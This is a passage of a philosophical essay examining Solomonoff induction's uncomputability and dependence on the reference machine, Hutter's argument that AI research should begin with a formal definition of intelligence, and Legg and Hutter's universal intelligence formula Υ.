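Levin's semimeasures do the same for probabilities, because they allow for machines that print a few bits and then nothing more. A program can list all the machines once these are included, and the mixture of everything on the list is again lower semicomputable. Levin's class therefore has a universal member, while the class of computable measures has none.

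Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use Putnam's construction to show that this universal member, $M$, isn't computable. If it were, we could build a computable sequence for which the probability $M$ assigns at least halves with every bit, so that the first $t$ bits have a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the mixture includes every computable sequence as a hypothesis. If this one has a weight of $2^{-100}$, dominance keeps its probability under $M$ at or above $2^{-100}$, which contradicts the halving at bit 101. $M$ is only lower semicomputable, which is a weaker property but seems to be just enough to meet both of Putnam's conditions in a looser form.

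### Predictions that no program can approach from below

The looser form of computability holds for $M$ but not for its predictions. The probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. A program can approach both numbers from below, but as the estimates increase, their ratio may rise or fall. Suppose the estimates so far are 0.03 for $M(x1)$ and 0.04 for $M(x)$, which gives a prediction of 75%. If the search then finds programs with a total weight of 0.02 that continue $x$ with a 0, the estimate of $M(x)$ rises to 0.06 and the prediction drops to 50%.

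A cleverer method of calculation can't avoid this. Sterkenburg proves it by supposing that some program does approach the predictions from below, and then using the program to build a sequence. The sequence starts with a run of ones. The program computes ever better lower bounds on the probability of another 1, for longer and longer runs, until a bound exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the predictor converges on every computable sequence, including "all ones". The true probability can't be lower than the bound, so it also exceeds 1/2. The sequence then continues with a 0, more ones until a bound exceeds 1/2 again, another 0, and so on. This sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below 1/2. The predictor therefore doesn't converge on it, which is a contradiction, so the program can't exist.

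Leike and Hutter had proved the same result less directly, using a failure in $M$'s predictions. In 2009, Hutter had asked about sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. He wrote that any child would soon predict the copies, but he didn't know whether $M$ would. Leike and Hutter rely on a later theorem that, for some such sequences, $M$'s probabilities for the copied bits do not converge to 1. If $M$'s predictions were lower semicomputable, one could define a semimeasure that uses them for the original bits and is certain about the copies. $M$ would dominate that semimeasure, and would therefore have to become certain about the copies too. Since it doesn't, its predictions are not lower semicomputable. $M$'s failure on the copies doesn't violate the regret bound, which limits only the total loss, because lower loss on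 the other bits can offset the loss on the copies.

The predictions are still limit-computable, as AIXI's actions are, which means that the estimates converge but a later one may be worse than an earlier one. Leike and Hutter compare this to an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any moment for a provisional answer. They regard limit computability as the least that any ideal model should offer, since an ideal that nobody can approximate is useless. Even this requirement excludes some versions of the theory. Rescaling $M$ so that its predictions add up to one keeps them limit-computable. Removing all the programs that stop printing seems a cleaner way to fix the same defect, but on some reference machines the result is no longer limit-computable.

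Putnam's argument also applies if we count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method and look for the best of those. A computer with access to an oracle, a device that determines which programs eventually halt, can calculate any limit-computable predictor exactly and build a sequence that defeats it. Sterkenburg notes that the two proofs repeat at every higher level of uncomputability, so however far we widen the class, it never contains a best method.

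A forecaster who approximates limit-computable predictions, as a defender might propose, still has to stop calculating at some point and announce a number. If a program can decide when to stop, say after a million steps, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide, nobody can follow the procedure. Sterkenburg also asks why we should use semimeasures at all if we give up on computability. A mixture of all computable measures is simpler, also learns every computable pattern, and gives probabilities that add up to one.

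I find no good answer to this if Solomonoff induction is supposed to be a method. 

Solomonoff induction may not need to be computable if it serves as an ideal for judging usable methods, but then it matters whether there is only one such ideal.

### Two machines, opposite predictions

Each choice of reference machine gives a different version of $M$, and the constant in the invariance theorem can be as large as one likes. In an extreme example from Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, $s$ is the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for $s$, so it gives $s$ a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A rigged machine prints $s$ if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. The rigged machine is universal, because it can run every ordinary program with one extra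 bit, but it gives $s$ a probability above 1/2.

The same trick can reverse a prediction. Let 1 stand for a sunrise, and suppose the Sun has risen every day for the past 10,000 days. We can rig a machine so that the program 0 prints 10,000 ones followed by endless zeros, while a 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program as before. Suppose that, on the ordinary machine, the programs that predict a sunrise tomorrow have a total weight of 1/1,000. On the rigged machine their weight halves to 1/2,000, while the program 0, which predicts no sunrise, has a weight of 1/2, so the odds against a sunrise are more than 1,000 to one.

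If the Sun rises anyway, the program 0 is ruled out. Every other program has exactly half the weight it has on the ordinary machine, so the two machines give identical predictions from then on. The invariance theorem can therefore hold even though the machines disagree completely about tomorrow. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that one can choose a machine to predict any continuation of a short sequence, but answer that the choice stops mattering as the sequence grows. This is true of any two machines fixed in advance, but no length is enough for every machine, since one could rig another to predict that the Sun will not rise on day 20,000.

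They also suggest putting existing knowledge in front of the data. A sequence that begins with everything science has discovered is already long, so the choice of machine should have little effect. This helps someone who picked a machine without looking at the data, because an off-the-shelf programming language is very unlikely to be rigged to favour a particular prediction about tomorrow's sunrise. It doesn't solve the problem in principle, because the scientific record is also finite and one can still rig a machine to favour a particular continuation of it.

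Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in the 1950s. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green until a certain date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is the other way round. In English, "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue". But in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" has to be defined using a date. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies the point to reference machines, some of which are "natural" and others "gruesome". Solomonoff's theory can't explain why we should expect green emeralds unless it gives a reason to prefer the natural machines.

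### The search for a natural machine

Rathmanner and Hutter propose counting a machine as natural if a short program can translate its programs for some reference machine that everyone accepts. Müller's rigged machine fails this test because the translator would have to contain a million random bits. But everyone would first have to accept a reference machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit that looking for the most natural one is "obviously a circular endeavor". The test is also too lenient. The sunrise machine passes it, since a short program can describe 10,000 ones followed by zeros.

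Müller tried to do without an agreed starting point. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The ordinary machine needs about a million specific bits to behave like the rigged one, which needs only a single bit to behave like the ordinary one. He therefore considered a random walk among all universal machines. Each step feeds the current machine a random bit and moves to whatever machine it now imitates, provided that machine is still universal. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would measure how natural the machines are, and could serve as weights for averaging the probability of a string over all machines.

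Müller showed that no such shares exist by constructing an endless chain of universal machines. After $i$ random bits, machine number $i$ becomes the next machine in the chain with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. A walk that starts at the first machine therefore has at least a 28% chance of following the chain forever, and so never returning. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

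A second proof gives a deeper reason. If one machine easily imitates another, it will do so just as easily after we relabel the outputs of both in the same computable way, such as by swapping all zeros and ones. Any shares would therefore have to give a string the same probability as all its relabelled versions. There are infinitely many of these, so every string would have probability zero.

The walk does settle on some smaller sets of machines. But if it settles on one set, it also settles on the relabelled version of that set, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Müller illustrates this with a box of gas, whose exact state can be written as a string by listing either the particles' positions or their velocities first. A string that is simple under one convention may be less simple under the other. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine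 must fail.

Müller's theorems cover only the approach through imitation, and his wider conclusion generalizes from that case. The generalization is persuasive because any other approach would also have to decide how to encode the world as strings. Three years after Müller's work, Hutter called the attempt remarkable but still listed identifying natural machines as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

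### Neth's dilemma

Without a natural machine, the defence has to rest on convergence. Any two versions of $M$ dominate each other up to a constant. Once rescaled to proper probabilities, they assign probability zero to the same events, and a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that their predictions almost surely merge as data accumulate. Neth accepts, for the sake of argument, that convergence resolves the worry about the choice of machine and that approximation resolves the worry about computability. He objects that one can't give both answers together.

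Any approximation we can use is a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that it can't learn and that it assigns probability zero. A different approximation may learn that sequence and fail on another. The two then assign probability zero to different events, so the guarantee that their predictions will merge no longer applies.

Two predictors can keep disagreeing however much data they share. Suppose one uses Laplace's rule, and the other gives half its initial weight to Laplace's rule and half to endless alternation. If the data are 010101…, the second predictor soon becomes almost certain of each next bit, while Laplace's rule never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. The second predictor's probability that the alternation will last forever approaches one, while Laplace's stays at zero. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush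 Stewart, which shows that this is a general risk. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the possibility that shared evidence will drive the two towards maximal disagreement.

Accepting only approximations that agree about which events are impossible would make them all rule out the same computable sequences from the start, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid such assumptions. A referee of Neth's paper suggested instead that an agent might hold one of the uncomputable priors as its real beliefs and use approximations only to calculate and report them, much as we use 3.14 for $\pi$. Neth doubts that a physical agent could hold such beliefs, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior. He admits that this depends on the difficult question of what it means for an agent to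 have a particular prior.

The comparison with $\pi$ also fails because we can calculate how far 3.14 is from $\pi$, but not how far an approximation is from $M$'s prediction.

Neth has shown that approximations may fail to merge, but not that good ones usually fail to. Two sensible approximations might agree closely on all the data we ever collect. But their agreement would depend on those particular approximations and data, and the convergence theorem for $M$ wouldn't explain it. Neth's argument counts against Rathmanner and Hutter's claim that Solomonoff's prior is "completely objective", but it doesn't affect subjective Bayesians, who regard starting beliefs as personal and never expected a guarantee of agreement.

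### What the preference for simplicity contributes

Advocates often present the success of Solomonoff induction as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg replies that the proofs don't use the principle. Convergence and the regret bound follow from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have a positive weight.

We can test this on the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by exchanging the weights of its two rules, so that the polynomial whose next value is 58 gets the larger weight and $2k$ the smaller. If the weights differ by a factor of $2^{40}$, the altered predictor is almost certain that 58 comes next. It is still universal and still converges whenever a computable process generates the data. If the next number is 10, it rules out the polynomial and predicts from the remaining rules. The exchange raises the bound on its regret relative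 to $2k$ by 40 bits and lowers the bound relative to the polynomial by the same amount.

Sterkenburg also points out that the link between probability and program length depends on how one describes the predictor. In the usual definition, the machine's input comes from fair coin tosses. If the coin instead gives 1 nine times out of ten, a program of twenty ones has a probability of about 12% and a program of three zeros has a probability of 0.1%, so the longer program gets more weight. Yet every predictor defined with such a coin can also be defined with a fair coin and another universal machine, and the theorems apply to all of them equally.

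More generally, any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable things, so every Bayesian predictor favours what is simple in some code. We learn little from the claim that a predictor favours simplicity until someone specifies the code, and choosing a code raises the same problem as choosing a reference machine.

Rathmanner and Hutter defend the preference for simplicity as common sense that nobody can do without. If your watch shows one o'clock, it may be one o'clock, but it could also be three o'clock with the watch two hours slow, or ten in the morning because a friend set the watch forward as a joke. All three explanations fit what you see, and if you gave them equal weight, you couldn't use the watch to tell the time.

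They make the same point against the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. That average treats pure noise as no less likely than order. They find this absurd because the world is full of structure. They argue that Solomonoff induction assumes only that there is some structure, without specifying which kind.

This is a good description of how people reason, but as a justification it is again circular in the way Hume described, since we know only from experience that the world is full of structure. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge a similar circularity in the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's assumption that a rule which fits enough observed examples will also fit the unobserved ones. They replace his assumption with Occam's razor and a general bias towards structure, from which they say one can prove that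 learning works. The proof may be sound, but the new assumptions need a justification as much as Mitchell's did.

A better argument for the universal prior is that it depends less on how we group hypotheses. If we spread our initial belief evenly over the possible proportions of black and non-black ravens, we expect half of all ravens to be black. If we instead record white and coloured ravens separately and spread our belief evenly over the possible proportions of the three groups, we expect only a third to be black, though we have learned nothing about ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the universal prior is approximately immune to such regrouping. This immunity again holds only up to a constant that depends on the machine, but an evenly spread prior doesn't have even this limited protection.

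Sterkenburg is right that the theorems give no support to Occam's razor, but the weights can still matter. Dominance guarantees only eventual success, and a forecaster with a thousand observations needs it sooner. If the true process has a short program on an ordinary machine, a forecaster whose prior favours short programs will find it with fewer errors. Whether the processes in our world have such short programs is an empirical question.

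### A gold standard to approximate

In 1997 Solomonoff wrote that his theory, though uncomputable, could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. A computer that searched every line of play to the end of the game would never make a mistake, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched far fewer lines and estimated the rest. They argue that because nobody will ever complete the full search, it makes little practical difference that perfect chess is computable in principle and Solomonoff induction is not.

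They can point to practical results. File compressors such as Lempel–Ziv, which shorten a file by finding repetitions, give a rough upper estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers have used compressors to measure how much one object helps to describe another. They reconstructed the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from DNA alone and used the same method to build a tree of more than 50 languages. The idea of what to measure came from the theory, even though the compressors detect only some kinds of pattern.

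The comparison with chess is imperfect because the rules of chess determine which moves are best, whereas the theorems give no basis for choosing among the infinitely many versions of $M$. Also, a chess program that searches less deeply is still a chess program, but any computable approximation to $M$ loses the ability to learn every computable pattern, which is what made $M$ a standard.

Researchers have recently invoked the same standard to explain deep learning. Large neural networks often do well on new data even when classical theory gives no reason to expect it. Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) that Solomonoff induction had "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". Sterkenburg cites their paper as an example of the usual way to approximate Solomonoff induction, by limiting quantities such as the number of steps each program may run.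 As the limits rise, the approximation approaches the original definition.

Sterkenburg reports that Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), studied untrained networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a single yes or no. They set the networks' parameters at random and counted how often each function came up. Functions with low complexity, measured with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, were exponentially more frequent, and the way they drew the parameters made little difference. They suggested that if real-world data are simple in the same sense, this bias would help explain why networks generalise. They also saw a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, which likewise keeps every hypothesis and strongly favours the simple ones.

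Sterkenburg objects that calling a method an approximation to Solomonoff induction is uninformative, because any computable method qualifies. Even Laplace's rule does, though it can't learn to continue 010101…. We can design a universal machine that runs Laplace's rule when its program starts with a short code, and reaches every other predictor only through codes longer than a million bits. An approximation that considers only programs of up to a million bits then consists of Laplace's rule alone, although raising the limit brings it closer to a genuine version of $M$. Rathmanner and Hutter had remarked, in the theory's favour, that any useful computable approach to induction arguably approximates Solomonoff's, but on Sterkenburg's account useless approaches do too.

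The advice to approximate the ideal is hardly more informative, because it doesn't specify which version of $M$ to aim for or which approximations do better in the short term. Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He would rather have researchers study the assumptions behind a learning method and the kinds of data on which they hold.

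The objection works against the label "approximation", but less well against Mingard and colleagues' experiment. The machine built around Laplace's rule is designed to fit an existing method. Lempel–Ziv compression dates from the 1970s, so nobody designed it to match neural networks, and the experiment could have failed to find a connection between the two. Sterkenburg himself calls the finding interesting and possibly significant. He objects that the link to Solomonoff's optimality theorems adds nothing to it, and he seems right. The theorems would still hold if networks favoured complicated functions, and they don't explain why so much of the data that people care about is easy to compress.

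## Must a theory of AI begin with a mathematical definition of intelligence?

Hutter wants more from mathematics than a standard for prediction. He thinks that AI research should start from an exact definition of intelligence. Most computer scientists, as Hutter describes them, work from the bottom up: they improve an algorithm, try it on small problems and extend its uses. He works from the top down. He starts with a formal definition, derives the agent that does best by that definition, and only then looks for approximations that a computer can run. His argument for this order has five premises:

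1. Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is.
2. Their disagreement leads to circular disputes and hides how much progress the field is making.
3. In other fields, making a vague notion exact has brought great advances.
4. Nobody has shown that this is impossible for intelligence.
5. Even if a formal definition leaves something out, the best one available is worth studying.

Hutter concludes that the definition should come first. This could mean that a definition is a necessary first step without which the field will stay stuck, or only that it is a useful step that some researchers should take while others build things. His wording fits both readings. He calls the lack of agreement the "key problem" in AI, but at the end of his essay he predicts only that exact foundations will "speed up progress".

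### What the disagreement costs

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) argues that a definition influences the path of research, and he finds the existing definitions "not equivalent and even incompatible". For example, a machine that could solve any problem but needed a trillion years for each would satisfy the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's definition of intelligence, "the ability to solve hard problems", but not the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, which requires the best use of limited time and other resources. Both definitions come from a survey by Legg and Hutter, who leave efficiency out of their own definition.

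The same survey suggests that the disagreement is mostly about details. Several definitions describe an ability to achieve goals, often in many kinds of environment. Legg and Hutter also report "a fair degree of consensus" among psychologists about what human intelligence is, at least in broad terms.

Psychologists began measuring intelligence without that consensus. In 1905 Alfred Binet put together a test of 30 short tasks, such as comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits, and the results predicted how well children did at school. Later tests of this kind are among the most reliable in psychology, although experts still argue about whether they measure intelligence or only part of it.

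Hutter himself gives another explanation for AI's slow early progress. He thinks the field's leading figures wrongly chose deductive logic over the probabilistic learning that Solomonoff and a few others recommended. He admits that this is a caricature. But if it is roughly right, researchers could have found the mistake by trying both methods on the same tasks, without defining intelligence.

The complaint about hidden progress is more convincing. If one program plays better chess and another translates better, nobody can say which is more intelligent without deciding how much each skill counts. A formula assigns weights to the skills, but people who disagreed about the weights will then disagree about the formula.

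### Whether exact definitions came first in other fields

Hutter's main historical example is set theory. In the late nineteenth century, mathematicians began to treat almost any describable collection of things as a set. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Mathematicians avoided the contradiction by adopting a list of axioms, now called ZFC, that permits only certain ways of forming sets. Hutter thinks that AI without an agreed definition of intelligence is like mathematics before ZFC, elaborate but fragile because it lacks a solid foundation.

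The order of events does not support his argument. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, more than thirty years before Ernst Zermelo published the first version of the axioms. The paradox also did the most damage to the most exact account of sets then available, Gottlob Frege's, which was already a formal system with explicit rules. Frege's exactness did not prevent the paradox, though it did allow Russell to show exactly what was wrong. Even ZFC does not define "set". *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus, 2011) describes the axioms as an implicit definition, and arguably a very fruitful one.

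Other notions on Hutter's list, such as infinitesimals and temperature, also became exact late. Newton and Leibniz based calculus on infinitely small quantities, and mathematicians used it successfully for about 150 years before anyone gave it rigorous foundations. Justus reports Carnap's conjecture that people first described temperature only with words like "hot" and "cold", then with comparisons like "warmer", and finally, once science emerged, with numbers. Carnap had little evidence for the early stages, but later historical research largely supports his conjecture. Similarly, naturalists wrote about the "balance of nature" long before ecologists gave it an exact meaning in the second half of the twentieth century.

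Turing and Shannon would have been better examples for Hutter's case than the ones he chose. Turing defined computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. In 1948 Claude Shannon defined the amount of information in a message and proved how fast one can send information over a noisy line with almost no errors. Engineers took until the 1990s to find practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit, but until then they could tell how far short they were. Hutter hopes that AIXI will guide AI researchers in the same way. But Turing and Shannon could draw on long experience with calculation and telegraphy. Engineers can also calculate Shannon's limit for a given line, while nobody can calculate AIXI's score or how far a given system falls short of it.

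So exact definitions have often helped a field, as the argument requires. They usually did so by organising what people had already learned.

### Short formulas and complicated things

Some people reject any formula for intelligence on principle. Legg and Hutter recall that the most common criticism of their work was that it was obviously wrong, but none of these critics could explain why. *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, a magazine article by Fievet (2005), quotes Legg's reply that this is "more a position of principle rather than a specific criticism". His reply is fair, because someone who says that a definition is impossible should give a reason.

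The usual objection to defining intelligence mathematically is that intelligence is too complicated. Hutter replies that simple rules can produce great complexity, and gives the example $z \to z^2 + c$. The rule starts with $z = 0$, and each step squares $z$ and adds a fixed number $c$. If $c = 1$, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, growing without limit. If $c = -1$, they alternate between −1 and 0 forever. When $c$ is a complex number, it can be pictured as a point on a plane. The points for which the results stay within bounds form the Mandelbrot set, whose edge shows new detail however far one zooms in. Hutter adds that the whole complexity of chemistry arises from the compact theory of quantum electrodynamics.

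These examples show that something can look endlessly complicated and still have a short, exact description, but they don't show that intelligence has one. Such descriptions are the exception, as they are for long strings. The Mandelbrot set also differs from intelligence because its rule defines it, and nobody had an earlier idea of the set that the rule might have failed to match. People already call children, dogs and chess players intelligent, so a formula for intelligence can be exact and still describe something else.

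Chemistry is a closer comparison, because chemists had their own ideas before physicists supplied the equations. But chemists made progress for a long time without those equations, and even now can't solve them exactly for most molecules. They still rely on their own concepts, such as acids and bonds.

Hutter (2005) proposes to formalise ideal rational behaviour rather than every aspect of intelligence. He expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, and in the preface to *Universal Artificial Intelligence* he concedes that a formal definition covering every aspect "seems difficult". He chooses rational behaviour because he thinks most or all known aspects of intelligence can be described as the pursuit of some goal. Whether this is good enough depends on how closely a definition must match the notion it replaces.

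### Carnap's standard for a good definition

Carnap, whose rules for induction Putnam had attacked, used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, describes his four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to serve its main purpose. It should have exact rules for its use. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws or prove theorems. If several candidates meet these criteria equally well, one should choose the simplest.

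The other aims can outweigh similarity. Whales once counted as fish because they live in water. Zoologists narrowed the concept to cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. These animals have much more in common, so the new concept supports more generalizations.

Carnap's own work on evidence shows how an explication can clear up a dispute. Hempel found that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap separated two meanings of "confirm". Evidence may make a hypothesis probable, or it may only make it more probable than before. A medical test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 0.1% to 5% confirms the disease only in the second sense. Some of Hempel's principles hold for one meaning and some for the other, so the absurd conclusion doesn't follow. Hutter hopes a definition of intelligence will bring similar gains.

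The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication only changes the subject. Carnap answered that the original problem often arises from the vagueness of ordinary language, in which case it is better to replace that language. Both have a point about intelligence. The average reward a machine collects may be all an engineer needs to know to compare two learning algorithms, but it may not matter to someone who wonders whether the machine is really intelligent.

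By Carnap's standard, a definition of intelligence doesn't have to cover everything people mean by the word. This supports Hutter's premise that an imperfect formal stand-in is worth studying, but not the claim that every theory of AI must begin with one. An explication is necessary only when the existing concept is too vague for the purpose at hand, and different purposes may require different explications.

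Ecologists, for example, have two exact definitions of stability. Under the first, a community of species is stable if it stays near its equilibrium after any small enough disturbance. Under the second, stability is the average total mass of the species divided by its typical fluctuation. A meadow with an average of 500 grams of plants per square metre and a typical fluctuation of 50 grams would score 10. Justus explains that the first definition lets ecologists use powerful mathematical methods but is very hard to apply in the field, since a strict check would require watching the community indefinitely. Researchers who work with field data more often use the second.

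Carnap also warned that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical version. Justus notes that making such a concept more precise can make it less fruitful. One person may be better than another at languages but worse at geometry, and a single score for both abilities could hide what a teacher or employer needs to know.

Legg and Hutter's formula Υ, which adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments, does best on exactness. They compared it with ten other proposals on twelve desirable properties and gave it full marks on everything except practicality, though they admitted that some of the marks were debatable. None of the twelve is fruitfulness in Carnap's sense. Wang's criteria do include fruitfulness, along with similarity to common usage, a sharp boundary and simplicity, but he arrives at a very different definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge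 and resources", which AIXI does not satisfy because it has unlimited computation. So people who accept nearly the same standard can still reach incompatible definitions.

### Turing's replacement for the question

The best-known way to avoid defining intelligence predates this debate and comes from Turing (1950). In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he asked whether machines can think but declined to define "machine" or "think". If the meaning came from ordinary usage, he wrote, the answer would depend on an opinion survey, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked instead whether the interrogator would be wrong as often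 as before.

This shows that one can study machine intelligence without first defining it. But Turing still wanted to replace the vague question with one in "relatively unambiguous words". This is close to what Carnap wanted from an explication, and Strawson could have accused Turing, like Carnap, of changing the subject. Turing's view differs from Hutter's only in what should replace the vague notion.

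Legg and Hutter think Turing's imitation game is a poor replacement for the question of whether machines can think. The result depends on the judges, and in at least one contest a human failed, with one judge explaining that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. A machine may also have to fake typing errors and pretend to be bad at arithmetic, which has little to do with intelligence.

Legg and Hutter also distinguish a definition from a test, using random sequences as an example. An infinite sequence of bits is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense if it has no significant regularity, or equivalently, if no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a limited set of tests, such as whether half of the bits are ones and whether each pair of bits is equally common. If randomness were defined as passing these tests,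 a regular sequence designed to pass them would count as random. The binary digits of π, for example, pass the usual tests, although a short program can print them. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and accept that every test of it will have flaws.

The same problem arises with intelligence. A program written only to solve IQ-test puzzles might score respectably and be useless for anything else. We would blame the test rather than call the program intelligent.

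The distinction is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can measure Υ exactly, but it doesn't show that Υ is the right definition. Martin-Löf's definition convinced mathematicians partly because other approaches classify the same sequences as random. For example, a sequence is random by his definition exactly when no betting strategy of a certain broad kind can win unlimited money on it. The choice of reference machine also doesn't affect which infinite sequences are random. Definitions of intelligence have not converged like this, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

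### Progress without a definition

Some researchers think the lack of a definition has been an advantage. *Defining AI*, a section of a 2016 report by an expert panel for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), says that having no exact, agreed definition of AI "probably has helped the field to grow". Researchers followed "a rough sense of direction" and got on with the work.

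The panel gave no evidence for this remark, which is more about the name of a field than about intelligence. AI100 immediately adds that "a definition remains important" and adopts one from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who defines intelligence as what enables something to act appropriately and with foresight in its environment. The panel's chair later replied to Wang's article in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020), whose title also suggests that he wanted a wider definition rather than no definition.

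The progress of AI since 2016 is much better evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists examples of what recent systems have done, such as finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting repairs, and moving a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Researchers built these systems without agreeing on what intelligence is. The report, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, concedes that modern advances are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", the body of work around AIXI. It adds that people may build superintelligent systems before they have unified the theory.

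This history refutes the claim that a definition is a necessary first step, though it can't show whether the field would have moved faster with one. The developers did use exact targets, which were useful even though they didn't define intelligence. They trained their models to reduce logarithmic loss, the same score that appears in the theorems about Solomonoff induction, and used benchmarks to compare the results.

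In 2006 Hutter started a contest with prizes for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. Since a good compressor has to predict text well, he saw the contest as a way of reducing intelligence to what he later called "hard file size numbers". Legg and Hutter mentioned the objection that a powerful compressor might not be easy to turn into a general-purpose AI. That objection looks weaker now that language models have acquired much of their ability by learning to predict text. These models are the best support for Hutter's premise that an imperfect stand-in for intelligence can be useful. But such a stand-in can also mislead, as the program that only solves IQ puzzles shows, and researchers may not find out whether it is useful or misleading until they have tried it.

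### Placing AGI and superintelligence on a scale

Genewein and colleagues also use Υ, which they call the Legg-Hutter score, more directly, to explain two terms they need for discussing how AI might develop beyond the human level. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything. In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and an ASI would reliably do better, perhaps ten times faster. AIXI lies at the far end of the same scale.

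They argue that because the score is continuous, they don't have to fix exactly where AGI and ASI begin, and that it matters only that the gap between the two is large. They add that their use of the score is "not literal".

The score gives them a reason to treat the human level as one point on a longer scale, and it gives that scale a definite top. It adds little else to their two definitions, which both rest on comparisons with people. The score may also give different results from those comparisons. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score much higher on Υ than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If humans do score low, a machine could reach the human level on Υ and still be unable to do most human jobs.

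Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI with thermodynamics, which doesn't directly provide a design for a modern engine. The history of engines fits the comparison. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for more than a century before 1824, when Sadi Carnot determined the most work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. Later engineers could use his result to see how much heat they were wasting.

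The arguments for defining intelligence support this weaker kind of claim. An exact definition is a useful step because people can use it to prove limits and because, as Legg and Hutter point out, critics can then be equally exact about what is wrong with it. Carnot, however, knew that heat and work were the right quantities to compare. Υ can be useful in the same way only if what it measures is close enough to intelligence, which depends on the assumptions Legg and Hutter built into the formula.

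## Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence, one assumption at a time

Legg and Hutter present Υ as starting from informal definitions of intelligence. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers about 70 of these: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests, described intelligence as the ability to "act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". Robert Sternberg called it the skill of achieving whatever you want in life. Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

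Legg and Hutter found three features in many of these definitions. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, relates to success at some goal, and depends on adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these features by defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

This sentence omits learning, reasoning and planning, which many of the definitions list. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, so a machine could also be intelligent through capacities humans lack. They concede that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively the correct one.

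### From the sentence to the sum

Legg and Hutter then turn each phrase into mathematics. The agent becomes a policy, $\pi$, and each environment a set of probabilities, $\mu$, as in the theory of AIXI. Goals become rewards, and the "ability to achieve" them becomes the value $V^\pi_\mu$, which here is the total reward the agent can expect, without discounting. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The "wide range" becomes the set $E$ of all such environments that are computable. Adding everything up gives

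$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu.$$

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ has no counterpart in the sentence. It halves an environment's importance for each extra bit in its shortest description.

An invented example with only three environments shows how much the weights matter.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
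| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **about 0.04** | **about 0.29** |

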